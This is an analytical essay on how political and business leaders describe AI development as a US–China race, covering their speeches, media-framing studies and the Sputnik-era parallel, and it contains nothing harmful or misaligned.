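# Leaders' Rhetoric about AI as a Decisive Race, and the Evidence on What It Does

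## What it means to call AI a race

Since 2017 political leaders and company heads have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, almost always the United States and China. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans soon compared the contest to the Space Race with the Soviet Union, which began with the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in the AI-policy publication Transformer, cites a sponsored magazine article in which a defence consultancy and a think tank ranked the AI race at least as high as the Space Race. Critics think such talk helps create a dangerous race, while defenders think it describes one that is already under way and that the United States cannot opt out of.

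President Donald Trump expressed the idea briefly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. The day before, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

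That answer makes sense only if four separate things are true: AI development has a finish line, or at least a prize; a rival is competing for it; the leader is in danger of losing the lead soon; and losing would be ruinous. Together these claims make up the race frame, which describes AI development as a contest between countries.

### Four claims in one metaphor

The finish line is the most disputed of the four. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", invokes victory in the Space Race as a model. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon. Because knowledge leaks, they argue, a leader's progress often helps its competitors advance too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1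 in September 2024, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions. Leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill.

People who speak of winning also define it differently. The Action Plan refers to "global dominance" and to setting the world's standards. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, the Democratic senator Mark Kelly (2026) writes that the finish line has to be economic opportunity for all Americans. A country could achieve one of these goals without the others, so a claim about who is winning means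 little unless the speaker defines winning.

The claim about the rival has more obvious support, since China plainly has large AI companies and a national plan, but a competitor can be strong and close without pursuing the same goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He thinks the stronger versions of the race story began as a fiction. The Austrian research institute oiip takes the opposite view and calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though for nobody else. Part of the disagreement is about the goal. China may well be competing hard for exports and factory automation while showing little interest in the all-powerful system that some Americans have in mind.

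Urgency is the part of the race idea that speakers most often borrow from the 1950s. A "Sputnik moment" is an event said to show a country suddenly that a rival has caught up or moved ahead. Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, used the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Senate speech he gave a week after DeepSeek's release. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said "Time is of the essence" in a tribute the White House reprinted in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

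Vice President JD Vance has raised the prospect of ruin, with Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. In an interview quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that a country that falls behind in AI never catches up, because each generation of the technology helps to build the next. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them.

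Many speakers make only some of these claims. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, sees a close rival but no end to the contest. He puts China "nanoseconds behind" and calls the contest an "infinite game", as Gulf News notes in *Who controls AI rules?*. The Harvard economist Jason Furman also sees two countries "constantly racing" and no such thing as winning, in an interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire as *Who'll Win AI Race?*. Leaders can also express urgency without naming a rival. When Benjamin Netanyahu launched Israel's National AI Program in August 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), he spoke of a "very short" window and of countries "left behind", but the remarks quoted by Israel National News name no opponent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, believes that a threshold is near and wants to keep AI from crossing it out of control. He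 told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" towards significant harm, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The four claims matter most in combination, because each removes a reason for waiting. A government that doubted there was a finish line could let a rival pull ahead and catch up later. If it doubted there was a rival, it could take its time. If it had a safe lead, it could pause, and if losing would do only limited harm, it could weigh that harm against the dangers of AI, as governments do with medicines and power plants. Even together, the four claims do not settle how fast to go. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the position of Amodei, who thinks that falling behind China would be dangerous but still wants slower development. On this view, a country with a lead can use some of the extra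 time to work on safety.

### Weapon or electricity?

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side adds weapons because the other does. James Lewis of the Washington think tank CEPA dates the term's prominence to the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century. In that contest, and in the nuclear one that followed, anyone could count battleships or missiles and say who was ahead. AI has so many possible measures (researchers, investment, chips, adoption by business) that choosing among them carefully can support almost any claim about who is ahead. Lewis also objects that most of the competitors in AI are private companies seeking profit.

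A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind. Two governments that would both prefer calm can still frighten each other into a build-up, because neither can see the other's intentions. This is the main reason to suspect that leaders' words might matter, since a speech about dominance is one of the few pieces of evidence a rival has about those intentions.

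The newer ideas concern how powerful AI could become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why some people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. AI systems already help with AI research. Better systems would help more, and each improvement could speed up the next in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country that controlled the resulting AI might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2014 with the phrase "complete world domination". A superintelligence might, for example, cripple an enemy's military command by cyberattack, or improve itself so quickly that nobody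 else's science could keep pace.

If a decisive advantage is possible, the race has a real finish line and the fear of losing is reasonable. By this logic, an article on deterrence from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that both governments may knowingly build unsafe technology because each fears the other's success more. But the premise is contested. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that Chinese developers are not years behind. Unless the advantage proved decisive at once, they would soon have superintelligence too, much as the Soviet Union soon had the bomb. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson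 wrote that they expected self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But by the end of November, Burnham was telling Parliament that AI which builds better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", so the question is more open than their article suggests.

Roggeveen argues that getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the powers were already fighting for survival, but that it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of those situations the United States and China are in.

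The alternative is to see AI as a general-purpose technology, whose value comes from spreading through the economy, as electricity's did. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On this view, when a technology is invented matters less than how many factories and hospitals use it. Furman makes a similar point by comparing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to ever faster cars. Most people can do without a car that does 500 miles an hour, though it matters to racing drivers, just as frontier models matter for cybersecurity and some research. People can hold this view and still call AI a race, as Gingrich 360's *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race* does when it likens AI to electrification.

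### From a speech to a rival's response

Some argue that calling AI a race can help create one. In this argument, a leader's statement changes what officials, investors or voters believe about how close the rival is and how much is at stake. Those beliefs change decisions about spending or how much risk to accept. The rival sees those decisions and speeds up, which gives the first leader new grounds for the original statement, and the cycle repeats. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

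Any of these links can break. The audience may already believe what the speaker says, or may believe it but approve the funding for some other reason. A rival may ignore the speeches and react to export controls on chips. The middle of the chain is the easiest part to illustrate. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering AI into a range of military systems, argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal study, describes officials and companies in both countries using the arms-race argument to resist regulation. This shows that people make the argument where it could affect policy, but it is harder to establish whether stricter rules would have passed without it.

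Race rhetoric may also affect the rival directly, without first shaping a decision. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that American rhetoric may weaken advocates of guardrails inside China, an effect that does not depend on military planning.

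The effects of race talk need not all be bad. Past races sparked innovation, as Axios concedes in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), even if the victories did not last. Many people would consider it a benefit if race talk raised spending on research without changing safety rules.

### Three obstacles to showing that talk has effects

If race talk and AI budgets rise together, the simplest explanation is that leaders talk of a race because one exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), an early paper on the subject, warned about the dangers of the rhetoric but granted that it "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambitions. If a rival's progress produces both the speeches and the spending, the speeches may have no effect on the spending. Survey experiments partly address this problem. Researchers randomly assign groups to read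 different messages, so they can attribute differences in the groups' answers to the messages. But these experiments measure effects on opinion and don't show whether the messages affect budgets.

The same interests may also produce both the talk and the policy. Transformer gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's later submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and attached it to every request. A company with that much at stake would lobby for looser rules even without talk of a race, and might get them. Transformer has its own ties to this debate, since its main funder also backed think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's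 China policy, as the article discloses. But the article also shows companies using the same argument for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia wants looser ones, and both say their policy would help America win. The argument alone can therefore hardly explain which policy a government picks.

Finally, officials may justify a decision with an argument that was not their reason for making it. On taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on safety. DeepSeek released its reasoning model the same day. Sacks then said the model showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Given the timing, the release is very unlikely to have prompted the revocation, though a more general worry about China may have. Arbel and Tokson see a similar risk in companies, which could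 use a race as a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety measures they did not want to pay for.

The usual remedy is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to see which arguments and pressures influenced it. Timing is useful evidence, as with DeepSeek, and so are private remarks, since people have less reason to perform when the public is not listening. Reporters who held background conversations with senior Biden officials wrote in January 2025 that every one came back to China. That is stronger evidence of sincere belief than a speech, although the officials knew they were talking to journalists.

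## What leaders have said, and how often

President Vladimir Putin made the most famous statement about the AI race on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, in a televised lesson called "Russia Focused on the Future". GantNews reported that the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. Putin told them that AI was the future of all mankind and that it brought huge opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The English wording is from the state-funded broadcaster RT, as quoted in Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.

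People who quote the line usually leave out what Putin told the children next. In the translation in AP's *Putin* (2017), he said it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and promised that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology with other countries, as it does with nuclear technology. Russia was nowhere near leading, so the promise committed it to little. Meyer's headline and AP's both included his prediction that the leader in AI would rule the world, but not his warning against one country controlling AI.

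The warning is less peaceable than it may sound, because fear of someone else's monopoly is a reason to compete. In November 2023 Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that the West must not be allowed to develop a monopoly on AI. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that he said in the same speech that he would soon approve a much more ambitious Russian AI strategy.

### The technological wave

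In his annual address to the Federal Assembly, Russia's parliament, on 1 March 2018, Putin also said that countries that managed to ride the "technological wave" would surge ahead, and that "those who fail to do this will be submerged and drown in this wave." *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (Coalson and Schreck, 2018) reprints the Kremlin's English text with a commentary. Putin was talking about technology in general. He mentioned AI separately, when he called for a legal basis for removing barriers to robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, as TASS reported. Citing the speech as a warning about losing an AI race narrows its meaning considerably.

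Putin was unusually specific about how falling behind would harm Russia. He said modern companies and attractive jobs would develop in more successful countries, and talented young people would move there. Russia would lose security, then economic opportunity, and eventually its sovereignty. He called the lag itself the main enemy and compared it to a chronic disease that the body often fails to notice. He was not warning of invasion: "It is not a question of someone conquering or devastating our land." Lawfare, a website on national security law, cited the passage as evidence that Putin now thought technological independence was vital to national survival. Technology policy had not been a high priority for him during Dmitry Medvedev's presidency.

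The date of the speech matters for judging Russian intentions from it, because Russia held a presidential election 17 days later. Putin traditionally gave the address in December, and Coalson and Schreck treat the postponed version as campaigning, although Putin told his listeners that the warning about technology had nothing to do with the election. A foreign government could equally have taken the passage as a declaration of ambition or as a president telling voters why the next six years were too important to entrust to anyone else.

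### 2025: Washington, Paris and Seoul

On 27 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington, Schumer told the Senate that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind." He did not say what would follow from falling behind. He also attributed the "Sputnik moment" label to others, saying that DeepSeek's announcement "has been called" that. Most of the short speech was about Congress. Schumer presented the announcement as proof that he had been right to make AI a priority in the previous Congress, and as a reason to extend the bipartisan work he had begun then.

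President Emmanuel Macron of France described Europe as outside the AI race and, within days, as back in it. "We are not in the race today," he told CNN before the AI summit he hosted in Paris that February. "We are lagging behind." Ataman and Quest report in *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says* that he wanted an agenda for closing the gap with the United States and China. He feared that Europe would merely consume AI and lose control over the technology's direction.

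On 10 February, at the summit, Macron's message was "We are back in the race". He still wanted AI to be "at the service of humanity" and regulation to guard against its dangers, according to *Macron Pitches Lighter Regulation to Fuel A I Boom in Europe* (2025), but the headline indicates that he also wanted lighter rules. In the official text of his closing speech that day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he greets investors along with ministers, heads of state and entrepreneurs. Little about European AI had changed since the interview, but leaders have reason to stress the gap when they want a government to act and the recovery when they want investors to come.

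The fullest official American statement is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its introduction, signed by David Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, begins by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue in one sentence that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. They then write that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". The plan therefore includes the allies among the winners, although its aim is American dominance.

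The plan then uses the race to justify a long list of policies. It proposes removing federal regulations that slow AI down, and steering federal AI money away from states whose AI rules might hinder its use. Data centres would get faster environmental permits and access to federal land. American companies would export complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, while officials enforced the limits on chip sales to China more strictly. The plan also recommends research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a biological weapon. The Trump administration thus used the race to argue mainly for deregulation and construction, but it also included some safety measures, with much less prominence. This is some evidence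 against the view that race talk always pushes safety aside.

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea has talked about AI often enough that his speeches to different audiences can be compared. On 8 September 2025 he inaugurated a National AI Strategy Committee in Seoul. He said that making Korea one of the world's top three AI nations was a core survival strategy, not a "hopeful slogan". The country had to choose, he said, between being a chaser at risk of obsolescence and a leader with infinite opportunities. He expected hesitation to bring technological dependency, industrial decline and deepening inequality, according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). Two months later, presenting his first budget to parliament, he told lawmakers that a country even one day late in AI would end up a whole generation behind, as Heesu Lee of Bloomberg reported in *South Korea's Lee puts AI centre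 stage in first budget speech*.

### 2026: one race or several

"There is no one AI race. There are several AI races," Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said in an interview at Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Cebu Daily News' *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations*. He named basic research, the use of AI in fields from healthcare to robotics, and the contest over whose technology other countries adopt. He thought neither the United States nor China was likely to win all of these, and that the two could remain intense economic rivals while holding back in some areas and collaborating in others. He wanted governments to rule out the worst dangers, including nuclear war driven by AI, but thought they would not manage it while they and leading companies were preoccupied with who would win.

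Lee moved in that direction when he went abroad. On 16 July 2026 he still told his ministers that the difference between leading and following was critical, but he now stressed the gain from leading. Even a slight lead "means we can make choices and enjoy endless opportunities", he said, in the translation in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Eight days later he addressed the heads of Korean and foreign technology companies at a summit in San Francisco (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). His speech, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), does not warn that Korea might be ruined, and the competition it describes is mostly among companies. Lee promised that Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the global supply chain, meaning above all the memory chips that Samsung and SK Hynix make. He also promised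 that Korea would adopt AI faster than anyone else and help other countries adopt it. He told the executives that the challenges "cannot be overcome through fierce competition alone".

In Seoul, Lee needed ministries and lawmakers to move fast, while in San Francisco he needed customers and partners, who would gain little from hearing that Korea will beat them. The change in message doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The two messages are compatible, since a country whose chips everybody needs is less likely to become dependent on others. But a sample that included only the Seoul speeches, or only the declaration, would misrepresent Korea's position.

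Company heads sometimes go further than politicians. In September 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces, warned that being left behind in AI might be a greater danger to a country than anything the technology itself does wrong, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026). His argument is more complete than most leaders' because it weighs the risk of losing against the risk of AI. It also serves Palantir's commercial interests, since the company sells AI to governments that fear being left behind.

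Trump first said "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September, in answer to a reporter during that month's dispute over slowing AI down, and he soon made it a slogan. He repeated it around 21 September in a Truth Social post that also likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'* reports that he promised to "be careful" and said that law enforcement and the courts could step in if necessary. He used the line again at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. By then he had decided that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead, so he corrected himself as he spoke, saying "whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligence, wins". RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic account on a conservative website, quotes the passage at length. Trump uses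 "super intelligence" to mean every kind of AI, not just superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Trump also told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control the technology. He also said that the country was leading China "by a lot". This is an odd use of the race frame, because a country that is far ahead has room to slow down. Schumer had argued that Congress must act because rivals were about to overtake the United States, whereas Trump used a wide lead to argue against restraint. If a narrow lead and a wide one both count as reasons for speed, the case for speed depends less on the state of the race than it appears to.

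Trump also spoke more mildly about China than the slogan suggests. In the same exchange with reporters on 13 September, he said that China had been "very fair with us" in recent years and that he and President Xi Jinping were "going to get along", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He blamed earlier American presidents for letting China take advantage. So a leader can insist on winning without describing the other side as an enemy, and listeners in Beijing could take either message from his remarks.

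### What a country loses by falling behind

These statements differ most in what leaders say will happen to a country that falls behind. In the mildest, the country misses an opportunity and has slower growth, fewer new companies and less choice. In stronger ones, it becomes dependent, having to buy its AI from others and losing its say over how the technology develops. In the strongest, it faces subjection or ruin. A missed opportunity is an ordinary economic loss, which a government can weigh against the harm from an accident. Dependence might justify subsidies for a domestic industry. Only subjection or ruin could justify accepting a serious risk of catastrophe to go faster.

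Lee's remarks of July 2026 are about opportunity. Schumer's speech is too, since he mentions nothing worse than losing the lead. Macron's fear that Europe will be a mere consumer is about dependence, as is Lee's 2025 list of hardships, even though Lee called the whole programme a matter of survival. Putin's language is at the strong end both times. He spoke of a ruler of the world in 2017 and of lost sovereignty in 2018, although the process he described in 2018 is a slow decline through emigration and lost industry. Vance's picture of Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI is stronger than any of these.

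Trump's slogan and the opening of the Action Plan are harder to place, since both describe the prize but barely mention the consequences of losing. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that everyone else loses, but not whether they lose a market or their independence. This vagueness is politically useful because people worried about jobs and people worried about missiles can both agree with the slogan.

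The leaders of middle-sized countries mostly talk about a different contest. Neither Macron nor Lee expects to dominate anyone. Lee aims for a place in the top three, which leaves room for the United States and China to finish ahead of Korea, and in his San Francisco speech he stopped ranking countries and talked instead about making Korea hard to do without. Macron named two countries that Europe had to catch, one of them an ally. Tharman, whose country is the smallest of the three, dropped the idea of a single race entirely. One would expect this from their positions, because a country that cannot win a winner-takes-all race has good reason to hope that the race is of another kind and to say that it is.

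Their talk also shows a conflict among Western allies that is often overlooked when attention is on China. Sacks's idea of victory, a world running on American technology, requires allies to buy the AI packages that the United States plans to export under the Action Plan. For France, buying one would be very close to the dependence that Macron described to CNN. American officials can count a sale to France as a win over China while French officials count it as a loss to the United States. European talk of a race may therefore bring money to European companies without making anyone in China less safe.

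Russia does not fit the pattern. It has been a minor competitor in AI, yet Putin made more sweeping claims than anyone here except Vance, perhaps partly because he measures Russia against the United States on every subject. The contrast between great and middle powers is only a reasonable reading of the speeches, because there are few leaders to compare and all were chosen for their well-known remarks.

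### Counting the race frame in the news

Quotations show what leaders have said, but a few striking ones don't show how common such talk is. The most careful attempts to measure it come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers studied news coverage rather than speeches. They defined the "competition" frame broadly, as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry" all counted.

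The first study, *Mainframes* (CSET, 2020), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military-affairs site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. Unlike the later counts here, it also recorded the purpose of each use of the frame. A use counted as "motivation" if it aimed to change the status quo, "explanation" if it described the state of the world, and "critique" if it attacked the frame itself. Schumer's speech would be motivation, Tharman's interview would be critique, and a news report that the United States and China are competing over AI would be explanation.

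Explanation was the most common purpose, though the shares of motivation and critique were growing. Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, carried more motivation and critique than Reuters did. Americans who used the frame for motivation came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Among foreign governments, those of France and Russia were most often connected with that use. The statements by Macron and Putin therefore seem to be part of a pattern that goes back some years in both governments.

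The number of articles using the race frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. More of these articles appeared in 2019 than in 2015, but total coverage of AI had grown faster. CSET's researchers took the decline in share as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied and sophisticated.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a much larger follow-up, used the LexisNexis database to search 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. A computer then looked for words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" and "superiority" within 20 characters of the mention, or about three or four words. The study also searched for three rival frames: "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets), "world without work" (machines replacing workers) and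 "economic gold rush" (AI as a source of enormous wealth).

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition, the frame that treats AI as a race, was the leading political story about AI in the American news of the 2010s. In 2020 it was far ahead, used about as often as the other three frames combined. The killer robots frame had nearly matched it in 2015, when a campaign to ban such weapons was attracting attention, but then faded. But only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 per cent of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four frames. Most of the rest had no political story, and many were financial reports or publicity for products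 that happened to contain AI.

The share of AI articles with the competition frame fell after 2015 and then levelled off. The share in 2020 was almost the same as the nine-year average of 1.4 per cent. But 2020 accounted for 43 per cent of all uses of the frame, because nearly half of the AI articles in the collection appeared that year. A writer could therefore accurately cite this study as evidence that race talk was growing rapidly or that it was stable.

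Imbrie and colleagues think the frame hardened among foreign-policy specialists between 2012 and 2015, and they suggest, with a "perhaps", that this encouraged general audiences to see AI as a competition too. If so, talk among a small group of experts helped shape what the wider public believed, which is close to the first link in the argument that rhetoric creates a race. But the only evidence is that specialist outlets took up the frame before general ones. Both could have been responding to the same events, such as China's growing investment in AI, which specialists may have noticed sooner.

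### What word counts miss

Much of the competition in these counts is between companies rather than countries. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30 per cent of the total. Companies that work on AI made up 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned in articles with the frame, compared with about 1 per cent for foreign governments. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that their frame mixes business rivalry with rivalry between states, and recommend that future studies separate them. Until studies do so, 1.3 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of the coverage found by the search that treats AI as a race between nations.

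Competition still ranks first without the three press-release services, with 1,193 uses to 610 for world without work. But the ranking varies a lot between outlets. In The New York Times, killer robots came up more often than competition, 121 times to 105, while on CNN competition led 119 to 55. Two people who followed the news closely could have formed different ideas of what worried the public. The database lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, two of the newspapers that people in Washington read most.

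The search probably also missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six containing a frame that the search had not detected. They present this as a small number, and 2.4 per cent is a low rate, but about 122,000 AI articles had no detected frame. If the same share of those contained one, the search missed nearly 3,000 articles, almost as many as it found. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could be less than half that or more than double.

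A word search can miss even famous statements. Neither "whoever wins AI wins" nor Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world contains any of the example search terms that Imbrie and colleagues give. An article about either remark would probably use "rivalry" or "arms race" somewhere, but the search would count it only if that word or phrase appeared almost next to "AI". A word search also cannot distinguish endorsing the frame from rejecting it. The larger study counts an essay arguing that there is no AI arms race as a use of the frame, because the essay contains the phrase "AI arms race". The first study could separate critics from advocates because its researchers classified the purpose of each use, which is much harder to do with millions of articles.

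The counts also do not measure what leaders say. Articles with the competition frame mentioned Donald Trump more than anyone else, but he was not necessarily the speaker. An article might mention him because someone complained about him, or because he was president when a company announced a product. A single remark such as Putin's could also generate dozens of articles, while a minister who made the same point every week to a parliamentary committee might generate none. The minister's remarks could easily have more influence on policy.

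Both studies also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and so before DeepSeek's success and the Action Plan, which means they can't show how common the frame is now. The larger one covers only American sources, so it can't show whether Korean or French newspapers treat AI as a race for dominance, a race against dependence, or something else. Anyone who repeats the studies will also have to revise the search terms, because both relied on finding "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the text, and since September 2026 the American president has wanted his government to write "super intelligence" instead.

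## What the Space Race and the missile gap show

Word counts measure how often people describe a technology as a race, but not the effects of describing it that way. Researchers can look for those effects in a race that is over. In the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American politicians spoke of two contests with the Soviets. One was for firsts in space, and both governments did compete in it. The other was for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and Americans thought they were losing it while they were ahead. Historians can now compare what politicians said with what officials knew and what the Soviet Union was doing, which nobody can yet do for AI.

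### What Eisenhower's government knew

Sputnik was a 184-pound ball with a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks. Soviet engineers set aside more sophisticated designs and built it in a month so that they could beat the Americans into space. It reached orbit on 4 October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reports that President Dwight Eisenhower's officials had been expecting a Soviet satellite by the end of that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it gave good warning. But the political scientist Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, also cites official forecasts of the event going back to 1946. In 1955 the CIA predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige".

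Eisenhower could probably have put a satellite in orbit before the Soviets did. The Army had a rocket that could have launched one as early as 1956, but he chose a rocket that the Navy had developed for atmospheric research, partly so that the programme would look scientific. He also wanted a precedent for flying spy satellites over other countries, and Sputnik set one when it crossed many borders and no government protested. According to a NASA history, Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, said four days after the launch that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Quarles also advised the cabinet that there was too little evidence to conclude that the Soviets were generally ahead, according to the Eisenhower Foundation.

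Sputnik revealed little new about Soviet weapons. Moscow had announced a working long-range missile 38 days earlier, and the world's press had given it little attention. The missile was far more dangerous, but people could hear the satellite on their radios and look for it in the night sky.

### How the race talk changed policy

Eisenhower did not want a race. He and the National Security Council ordered officials to "play down competitive aspects" of the satellite programme because they feared that talk of competition would increase demands for it. At a press conference on 9 October, he described Sputnik as "one small ball in the air" and said it posed no additional threat. He also told reporters that the satellite and the Soviet missile were "related only indirectly" (*The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower, 1957).

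His critics treated the two as the same. Senator Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said Americans now knew "beyond a doubt that the Russians have the ultimate weapon". The editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week wrote of a "technological race" that was perhaps the most significant event of the age. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. His aide George Reedy thought the party needed a stronger issue than racial integration, which was hurting it everywhere outside the South. Reedy told colleagues that Sputnik, "if properly handled", would "blast the Republicans out of the water".

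Polls suggest that the public reacted more calmly to Sputnik than the National Archives' account, which describes politicians and average Americans alike as shocked. In a Gallup survey taken a week after the launch, only half of Americans said they were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61 per cent thought satellites would probably serve good purposes. Barnhart reports that historians now largely believe the hysteria occurred among politicians and journalists. If so, race rhetoric can change policy without first frightening the public, as long as it frightens or tempts enough people in Congress.

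The effect on Eisenhower is unusually well documented. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes, and admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need". He insisted on a quick American satellite launch despite warnings from scientists, and in December the rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. He first wanted the Defense Department to run all space projects, so that nobody would waste money on glamorous ones, but in 1958 he backed a separate civilian agency, NASA. He later conceded that it rested on "psychological values". Few cases come closer to showing that the talk itself had an effect, because Eisenhower rejected the idea of a race but spent money because other people had accepted it, and said so in private.

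Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) presents the act as a result of technological competition with the Soviet Union. Sputnik's effect on what schools taught is harder to establish. According to Astronomy magazine, scientists had their own reasons for wanting reform. High-school science mostly covered everyday matters such as nutrition and how household appliances worked, and they wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data. The alarm probably made Congress more willing to pay for reforms that scientists already wanted.

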